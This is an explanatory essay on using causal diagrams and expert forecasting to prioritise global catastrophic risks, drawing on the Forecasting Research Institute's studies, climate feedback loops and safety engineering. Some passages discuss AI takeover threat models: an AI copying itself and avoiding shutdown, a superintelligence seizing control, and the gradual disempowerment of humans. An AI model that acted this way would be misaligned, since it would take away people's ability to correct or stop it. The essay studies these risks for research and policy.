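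MTAIR's members described this part of their model as much less finished than the rest, and they often could not tell which risks an agenda was supposed to reduce. For example, iterated distillation and amplification seemed to concern the choice of training objective, but not necessarily whether a trained system would adopt that objective. They also didn't know how to represent research that falls short of its goal but produces useful ideas. The model would assign such research no value, although partial success may be the most likely outcome.

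Two other agendas were harder still. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical work on highly reliable AI agents. Researchers disagreed about its value and even about what they were disagreeing over, and a post setting out three possibilities did not produce a consensus. The other was transparency research, which aims to show what is happening inside an AI system. It could help several agendas, so it did not fit a model that gives each agenda its own path. A funder who took the model literally would probably undervalue this research.

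The project asked researchers to explain how their agenda would reduce risk, what kind of AI it assumed, how long it would take and what partial success would achieve. One replied that his work was useful mainly if people built advanced AI by copying the brain's learning methods. He doubted that the exact probability of this mattered, because the field could afford to pursue his approach and its rivals together. If he was right that there was enough money for both, studying which kind of AI will arrive first would have little effect on which approaches to fund, at least until budgets became tight. The model predates ChatGPT, so anyone using it now would have to update the research agendas it covers and its assumptions about AI progress.

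### Finding the step where two researchers disagree

Researchers can also find questions by drawing their diagrams separately and comparing them. Aird pointed out that this can expose a missing path, and can reveal a disagreement even when two people give the same total, because their differences over individual steps may cancel out. A researcher who believes in the careless world described earlier will recommend different projects from one who believes in the fragile world, and they might never find out why if they discuss only the total.

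This disagreement makes it worth researching how often laboratories release pathogens, because the evidence could change which project a funder supports. Aird acknowledged that comparing diagrams can't show which is better.

A disagreement may also be about definitions or morals rather than facts. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk, sorts the premises behind opposing views into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Two people might agree on every arrow leading to a permanent loss of human control but disagree about whether that outcome is a catastrophe, and more research on the earlier steps would not reduce their disagreement.

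### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find informative questions more systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes its project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a fall in population to below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewees then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate a lot.

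A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that connects the events in such questions to a final outcome, and its arrows don't have to represent causes.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick forecasts and the judgements of colleagues who knew the experts' views well to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. In the end, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

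The measure was the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that an answer would remove on average:

share removed = (uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer) ÷ uncertainty now

Uncertainty here means entropy, which for an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty about an outcome with probability p can be measured by its entropy, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10%. They think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and they would raise their estimate to 30% if it did and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Their uncertainty is 0.469 bits now and would average 0.405 bits once they knew whether the event happened, so the answer would remove about 14% of it. An event that would raise their estimate to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening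 would remove about 0.5%. Ranking questions by how much uncertainty their answers are expected to remove therefore favours events that are both plausible and important.

Here are some of the average ratings:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2050, will AI unintentionally kill over a million people, with no effective response? | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, will AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling freely or using their money, or restrict them in similar ways? | 3.55% | 1.26% |
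| By 2030, will experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be practical to make? | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, will there still be no highly capable AI that experts consider aligned? | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By mid-2027, will OpenAI say it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence? | 0.28% | Not asked |

The last of these was the best of the 10 platform questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference. Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few raters and questions, that difference could easily have been due to chance.

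The ninefold figure is weak evidence about how much better the method is. Only seven or eight people rated each question, and one strong opinion considerably raised the rating of the question about voting and travel. Every question had at least one rater who would learn little or nothing from it. The same superforecasters had also helped choose most of the interview questions for being informative, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that popular questions are often interesting in their own right, so a deliberate search for informative ones was likely to do better. The quick screening was also unreliable, since it had eliminated the question that eventually ranked highest.

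Many raters found conditional forecasts difficult. At first they often gave answers implying that extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. The superforecasters' average estimate of the chance of extinction also rose, from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up survey in early 2024, largely because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates.

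Even accurate ratings would show only how much an answer would change someone's estimate of extinction risk. The value of information in the example with projects A and B depends on whether an answer would change a decision. The top question may stay open until 2050, too late to guide grants made now, and no study can settle it in advance. Questions like this are more useful as warning signs. A government could decide today what it would do if AI systems began preventing people from voting, and then watch for that.

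In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after such a warning as without one. This surprised one reader, because a warning might frighten governments into acting. The warning could be evidence that AI was more dangerous than people had believed, and the reaction to it could still reduce the risk. The experts' numbers combine these two effects, so nobody can use them to estimate how much the reaction would help.

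### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The institute also looked for questions that would bring two opposing groups closer together. In the spring of 2023, it recruited 22 people with very different views on AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The groups therefore represent two sides of an argument rather than the range of expert opinion.

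The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours over eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not why their estimates changed.

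The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

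The figure is this small partly because each side usually expects the answer that fits its existing view, and so expects to change that view very little. The institute makes the related point that if one question were likely to settle most of a dispute, the two sides would already disagree less. The most informative questions also differed between the groups. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment, while sceptics wanted to see whether AI developed lethal technologies or harmfully sought power.

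The sceptics and the concerned group differed mainly on timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of powerful AI arriving by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group) and of AI doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years (30% and 40%). Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

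The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. All three could be steps on a causal diagram, and researchers could study them, though they are unlikely to settle any of them by 2030. These disagreements reflected a more general difference in starting points. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species such as humans.

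This kind of stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

Whether the two groups' disagreement about AI risk needs resolving depends on the decision being made. Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics this century at about 1 in 10,000, and the sceptics' estimate for AI, 0.12%, is 12 times that. A funder comparing these two risks by size alone would put AI first on either group's estimate, so resolving the disagreement would not change the choice. But Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, lies between the two groups' estimates for AI, so a funder choosing between engineered pandemics and AI would have good reason to pay for evidence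 about which group is right.

The probabilities in both studies are now mostly of historical interest, because AI has advanced a great deal since the participants made their forecasts. One commenter on the collaboration argued that if a case for high risk fails to persuade people with good track records, it is probably weak. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives some reason to doubt this. It examined 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. The questions were all short-term, so the result doesn't show whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

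Questions that resolve in 2030 will be a harder test. They should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute has also started to ask the same people the same question again. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that returned in 2026 to a question from the summer of 2025. Repeated surveys can show whether people change their estimates by as much as they said they would, which matters because the ratings in *Conditional Trees* rely on the assumption that they will.

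### Evidence that diagrams have changed priorities

There is very little public evidence that any funder or research group has moved money or staff because of a causal diagram of catastrophe. The clearest statement comes from GCRI's two founders, Baum and Barrett (2017), who describe a framework for studying all the major risks, and the options for reducing them, in one analysis in *Towards an integrated assessment of global catastrophic risk*. They say that the framework structures much of GCRI's thinking and activity. They are in a good position to know, but the framework is much broader than a diagram, and their statement is too general to show that GCRI started or dropped any particular project because of it.

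The case for related methods is stronger. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction* credits risk and decision analysis with an important part in reducing many risks. Nuclear regulation, described earlier, is a documented example. However, reactor engineers had records of failed valves and pumps, and nobody has comparable records of civilisations failing to recover.

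Open Philanthropy paid for both of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies. This shows that a large funder wanted better questions, but not that the answers changed its grants. In a discussion under the forum post *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive described practical work that had mostly assessed risks and safeguards where AI might help people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. That work used forecasts, but it is not evidence that conditional trees or causal diagrams changed anyone's priorities.

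Forecasting platforms could fairly easily have used the measure from *Conditional Trees* to sort their questions by how informative they are. No public platform had done so when McCaslin and colleagues published the report in August 2024, although they had discussed the idea with Metaculus and posted several of their own questions on two platforms.

Funders rarely publish the reasoning behind each grant, so diagrams may have influenced their decisions without outsiders knowing. A funder could test with little effort whether a diagram changes its priorities by ranking its possible projects before anyone draws one, ranking them again afterwards, and publishing both lists. If the lists differed, that would show that the diagram had influenced the funder, but not that the new ranking was better.

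## Feedback, slow catastrophes and missing paths

A funder can rank its projects before and after drawing a diagram to see whether the diagram changed the ranking, but both rankings may leave out the same danger. Aird and colleagues' Convergence Analysis post lists several things they did not design their diagrams to capture, including slow catastrophes, feedback, interactions between risks, and existential catastrophes that involve neither extinction nor collapse.

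A nuclear war does most of its damage quickly, while global warming takes decades. Slow change gives people more time to adapt, although the new conditions may last longer. A slow catastrophe is hard to place in a diagram that separates prevention from mitigation at the first injury or death, because nobody can say, for example, when the first death from warming occurred.

The diagrams omit three kinds of existential catastrophe from Bostrom's typology. Humanity might stop developing far short of what it could achieve, reach advanced technology in a way that permanently spoils the result, or build a good civilisation and later ruin it. Aird and colleagues mention two possible feedback effects: surviving a catastrophe could make people more cautious about later research, and a collapse followed by recovery could change every step of later risks. They expected that others could adapt the diagrams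 to cover some of this.

### Why a loop needs a different diagram

Feedback occurs when an effect influences its own cause. Hunger can lead to conflict, and conflict leads to more hunger when farmers flee and roads close. Anyone can draw that as two boxes with an arrow each way, but the arithmetic of a Bayesian network then breaks down. Suppose the chance of hunger in some country is 80% if there is conflict and 30% if there isn't, and the chance of conflict is 80% if there is hunger and 30% if there isn't. Multiplying one entry from each table, as the network's formula requires, gives

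| | Conflict | No conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| No hunger | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Exactly one of these four situations must be true, so the numbers should add up to 1. They add up to 1.25.

One remedy is to repeat the nodes for each time step. Hunger this year affects conflict next year, which affects hunger the year after. No arrow runs backwards in time, so there is no loop and the usual formula works. With the same percentages, a year of hunger raises the chance of hunger two years later from 45% to 70%, and four years later from 56% to 63%. The effect shrinks to a quarter of its size every two years, so in this country one bad year doesn't start a permanent decline.

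Repeating the eight boxes of the full 2020 diagram for every year from 2027 to 2100 would enlarge the diagram to 592 boxes. An analyst could reuse the same probabilities every year, but only by assuming that the links stay equally strong for most of a century.

The other remedy is a causal loop diagram, which allows loops but does not include probabilities. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables change in the same direction, as when more conflict brings more hunger. A minus sign means they change in opposite directions, as when a larger harvest brings less hunger. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing and adds to any change that enters it. A loop with an odd number is balancing and counteracts the change.

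### Climate change, food and collapse

Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, built a causal loop diagram from published evidence. They examined about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 onwards to study how climate change affects societies through food. Because no modern society has collapsed as ancient ones did, they looked for studies of three proxies for collapse: starvation (9 studies), deaths in conflict (20) and emigration (12).

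The researchers drew a separate diagram for each study, with about 950 variables and 1,150 links in total. They then merged similar variables until 39 variables and 105 links remained. Drought, sea level rise and crop disease, for example, all became "environmental risk factors". Where studies disagreed about a link, the researchers used the version found in more of the individual diagrams. Software counted 32,000 feedback loops in the merged diagram.

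In the main path, warming reduces harvests, food becomes scarcer and more expensive, and this leads to starvation, conflict and emigration. Conflict makes food even scarcer, which completes a reinforcing loop. Another loop crosses borders. People who leave one country can strain food supplies and public services in the next, and the resulting tensions can lead to conflict there.

Some of the links also form a balancing loop. A larger population produces more emissions and so more warming, which reduces harvests and causes hunger, and the deaths from hunger shrink the population. This loop has three minus signs, and it restrains warming through those deaths. "Balancing" only means that a loop resists change, so someone looking for places to intervene would want to weaken this one.

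The signs give directions without sizes, which is the main reason the diagram can't produce a probability. Suppose a drought adds 10 units of hunger, and each trip around the conflict loop adds a fraction k of what the previous trip added. If k is below 1, the eventual total is

10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.5 the total is 20 units, and with k at 0.9 it is 100. If k is 1.1, hunger keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. The diagram shows the same two plus signs in all three cases. The value of an intervention also depends on k, since reducing k by 0.1 prevents 50 units of hunger if k was 0.9 but about 3 if it was 0.5. Funders would need an estimate of k, which the diagram doesn't contain. The diagram also leaves out delays, so it can't show whether a loop takes a month or a generation.

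Richards and colleagues drew thicker lines for links that more studies had examined, so thickness does not show the strength of an effect. The collection has more studies of conflict than of starvation, partly because good datasets on conflict exist. A thin or missing line may mean that few or no researchers have studied the link, or that the keyword search missed their studies. Richards and colleagues found no empirical study connecting starvation, conflict deaths or emigration to the collapse of a modern society, which is the step that matters most for existential risk.

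### Crises that combine

The food diagram follows one hazard through many variables. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes how strain in several systems can lead to a global crisis in three stages. First, several stresses combine within one system, such as energy or finance, until its behaviour changes. Second, similar changes in other, largely separate systems happen at about the same time and interact to produce a much bigger crisis. Third, that crisis spreads around the world.

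They connect this pattern to the growing scale of human activity, a loss of diversity and closer connections between systems. One of their case studies is the food and energy crisis of 2008. Expensive oil raised the cost of farming and made it more profitable to turn crops into fuel. Governments that restricted grain exports to protect their own people then pushed world prices higher. A diagram of any one system would have shown only part of this. The case is good evidence that crises can combine, but weak evidence that such a combination could cause an existential catastrophe, because the world recovered.

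In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) try to extend this kind of thinking to the worst outcomes. Besides hazards and vulnerability, their framework includes amplification, in which a society's own reactions and connections make the damage much larger than the initial impact. They borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. World food trade works similarly, since imports make up for a local crop failure but leave importers exposed when many exporters fail together.

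Their framework also includes latent risk, which is dormant now but would become active under other conditions. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. A diagram of the war alone would omit that warming, as would a diagram of the spraying programme that assumed it would continue. People have also burned much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach. This depletion does little harm to a society with modern drills, but it might keep the survivors of a collapse from industrialising again.

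Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't a complete causal model. It adds useful questions to a diagram, such as which systems would fail together and what would happen if a programme stopped suddenly. They also suggest looking for leverage points, where a small action would have a large effect, but leave most of that search to future research. In the hunger example, a link in a loop with k close to 1 would be a leverage point.

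### Decisive and accumulative risk from AI

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses loops and connections to compare the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence abruptly takes over, while in the accumulative hypothesis, society slowly weakens until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
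| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of harm | One system's actions quickly affect all of society | Local harms build up and worsen one another |
| Connections | The superintelligence can reach every essential system | Various AI systems each reach some essential systems |
| Feedback | One-way loops strengthen the superintelligence's position | Loops run in many directions between AI, politics and the economy |

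Her example of an accumulative path takes place in 2035. Convincing fake videos distort elections, criminals break into household devices, and governments use AI to watch their citizens, who lose trust in institutions. Trading algorithms make markets less stable. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, and society, already weakened by these problems, can't cope.

If the decisive hypothesis is right, it makes more sense to focus on a small number of powerful AI systems by giving them safe goals, limiting what they can access and keeping the ability to stop them. Kasirzadeh argues that under the accumulative hypothesis, preventing existential catastrophe also requires dealing with surveillance, manipulation and other harms that researchers usually call social or ethical risks. No single developer controls these harms, so much of the work would fall to regulators, election officials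 and the operators of banks and power grids.

Suppose an attack on that scale happens once every 20 years on average, and causes permanent collapse 1 time in 1,000 in a healthy society and 1 time in 10 in a weakened one. The yearly risk of permanent collapse is then 1 in 20,000 for the healthy society and 1 in 200 for the weakened one. Better protection for the grids might halve either figure. Restoring the weakened society to health would presumably cost far more but would cut its risk a hundredfold, and a diagram that began with the cyberattack would leave this option out.

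The weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis is the claim that the collapse would be irreversible. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and long dictatorships, so the claim needs some reason why they wouldn't recover from this collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to find the threshold beyond which social harms become existential, and calls for dynamic models and early warning signs. Without a threshold, almost any harmful use of AI could count as a step towards catastrophe, and the hypothesis would give a funder little help in deciding which uses to address.

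The two hypotheses can both be true, and Chin draws separate pathways for sudden and gradual loss of control. But speed alone doesn't show which hypothesis applies. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) study harms that emerge when many AI agents interact, and give examples at both speeds. A mistake in a power grid run by AI agents could cause a sudden, widespread blackout without any superintelligence being involved, while algorithms that rank social media posts could gradually divide a society.

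### Existential outcomes without a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh's accumulative path still ends in a collapse. The second term in the formula from Sienicki and Sienicki covers outcomes without a catastrophe, such as the gradual handover of decisions described earlier, during which people may even remain prosperous:

AI systems take over important decisions → people lose meaningful influence → realistic ways of regaining it disappear → permanent disempowerment

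Each transfer of authority could be sensible, because the AI system makes better decisions than the official it replaces. People might keep formal powers, such as the right to vote, after those powers had stopped affecting anything important.

The path through a catastrophe has different steps: an AI-related failure has large effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and the survivors can't preserve or rebuild enough. The initial failure could come from a misaligned system, a person misusing a system that works as intended, a careless organisation, or competition between developers. Emergency response and food stores can help on this path, but they don't help people who are well fed and have lost control of their future.

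Leaving out the disempowerment path can make a harmful intervention look good. Imagine a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe, with a 10% chance that it would have an existential outcome, and a 0.3% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe. The total is

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.003 = 0.005

or 0.5%. Now suppose governments let AI systems manage emergencies, which halves the chance of a catastrophe but makes disempowerment half as likely again. The total becomes 0.55%. A diagram with only the first path would show the risk falling from 0.2% to 0.1%.

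The disempowerment path is also harder to monitor, because there may be no event that prompts people to respond. Evidence that humans have little influence today wouldn't show that they had lost it permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki say that showing permanent loss requires explaining why people could no longer challenge decisions, replace the systems or change the rules. This suggests practical checks, such as whether a hospital or ministry could still operate after switching off its AI. But Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale for human influence, and deciding how much of it people must lose before the outcome counts as existential is partly a value judgment.

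### An objection from safety engineering

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether chains of events explain accidents well. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that analysts choose events and links subjectively, and that their choices affect what people fix.

In June 1972 a cargo door opened on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot landed the plane. Investigators and engineers recommended design changes. The manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and only tried to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died in the crash.

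People can agree on the events in a causal diagram and still dispute how they are linked. In 1995, an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after the pilot asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon. Leveson gives seven explanations of why the pilot typed "R", from being in a hurry to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. The first suggests better checking in the cockpit as a remedy, and the last suggests an international agreement. An arrow from "military exercise" to "false alarm" in a model of nuclear war could have just as many explanations.

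Her more serious objection is that chains leave out conditions that build up over years. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 2,000 people. One chain begins with a worker who washed out pipes without a safety disk in place, which let water leak into a storage tank. But managers had already turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable in order to save money. The equipment for neutralising and burning off escaping gas wasn't working, and the water sprays couldn't reach the height where the gas came out. The company had cut maintenance and operating staff by half. The engineer Jens Rasmussen, whom Leveson quotes, argued that if extra precautions prevent the "root cause" of such an accident, another cause will probably trigger it later.

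Suppose a plant in that condition has five possible triggers, each with an independent 2% chance of occurring in a year. The chance that at least one occurs within 20 years is 87%. Eliminating one trigger lowers that chance only to 80%. Preventing one kind of cyberattack has much the same limitation if several other shocks could bring down the society.

The usual defence of chains, which is good but limited, is that they still show where barriers are or could be. Every failed device at Bhopal belongs at a particular point between the leak and the deaths, and putting the steps in order shows that working refrigeration could have prevented the explosion and that a prompt warning could have saved people after it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the steps should be separated because evidence for one doesn't establish the rest. Without a chain, someone could show that AI might cause serious disruption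 and treat this as proof that it could cause extinction.

A chain of events doesn't explain why so many barriers failed at the same plant. Cost-cutting was a common cause of those failures, like the staff shortage in the laboratory example. Adding it to the diagram as a node answers part of Leveson's objection, but the choice of what to draw is still subjective.

The DC-10 case also suggests where to put a barrier when people disagree about the cause. In 1975 American regulators required all wide-bodied jets to tolerate a 20-square-foot hole in the fuselage. This requirement protects passengers whether the hole comes from a badly designed door, a careless handler or something nobody has thought of.

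### Paths that nobody drew

A funder who divides money among the steps on a diagram gives nothing to a path missing from it, and that path may then become the best place to spend. Suppose the drawn paths carry a 3% risk and an undrawn one carries 1%. Halving either risk costs $10 million the first time, and each further halving costs twice as much as the last. After two halvings, the drawn paths carry a 0.75% risk, and spending another $40 million on them would remove 0.375 percentage points. The first $10 million spent on the undrawn path would remove 0.5 points, more than five times as much per dollar.

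Aird and colleagues warn that ignoring paths that bypass some of the steps in their diagram could leave risk estimates and interventions "fatally misguided". They list what the diagram omits, but a reader who copies only the diagram won't see that list.

The omissions probably follow a pattern. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, compare modern accounts of catastrophe with the story of the great flood, in which a sudden disaster arrives from outside and a few people with advance warning survive. They point out that slow processes within society make poorer stories and attract less attention. If they are right, people drawing diagrams will tend to include asteroids and hostile superintelligences but leave out the gradual weakening of institutions.

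The simplest remedy is a catch-all node, the "leak" term described earlier, which can change priorities as well as the estimated total. Suppose the drawn paths have a total probability of 3%. A specific programme would cut that by a quarter, or 0.75 percentage points, while a general programme would cut every path by a fifth, or 0.6 points in total. If the analyst adds 1% for unknown paths and the general programme works equally well on them, it removes 0.8 points and becomes the better choice. This result depends heavily on the guess of 1%. The node also doesn't identify a specific task, because it contains no steps to interrupt.

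Having several groups draw the same risk independently does more to find the missing paths. It can also give a rough idea of how many remain, by a method ecologists use to count animals. If one group finds 20 paths and another finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first group's list, the second group found 60% of the first group's paths. If it also found 60% of all paths, there are about 25. Together the groups found 23, so about two are missing. The method assumes that the groups' omissions are independent, but two groups of AI researchers who have read the same books will overlook many of the same things. An epidemiologist, a grain trader and someone who has run a power station would probably find more paths, but they would need longer to agree on what the boxes mean.

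General resilience can help even against paths that nobody has discovered. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend keeping backups of essential infrastructure, dividing it into parts that can't all fail together, and maintaining a variety of ways to respond. These measures cost money every year, and companies that compete on price have reasons to drop them. Resilience can also preserve harmful systems, such as a permanent dictatorship with secure food supplies and loyal police.

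How much a backup helps therefore depends on what it preserves. Keeping enough trained people to run power grids, hospitals and courts without AI would help after a cyberattack, and would make it easier for a society to take back decisions it regretted handing over to AI. It wouldn't help against a danger that killed the trained people first.
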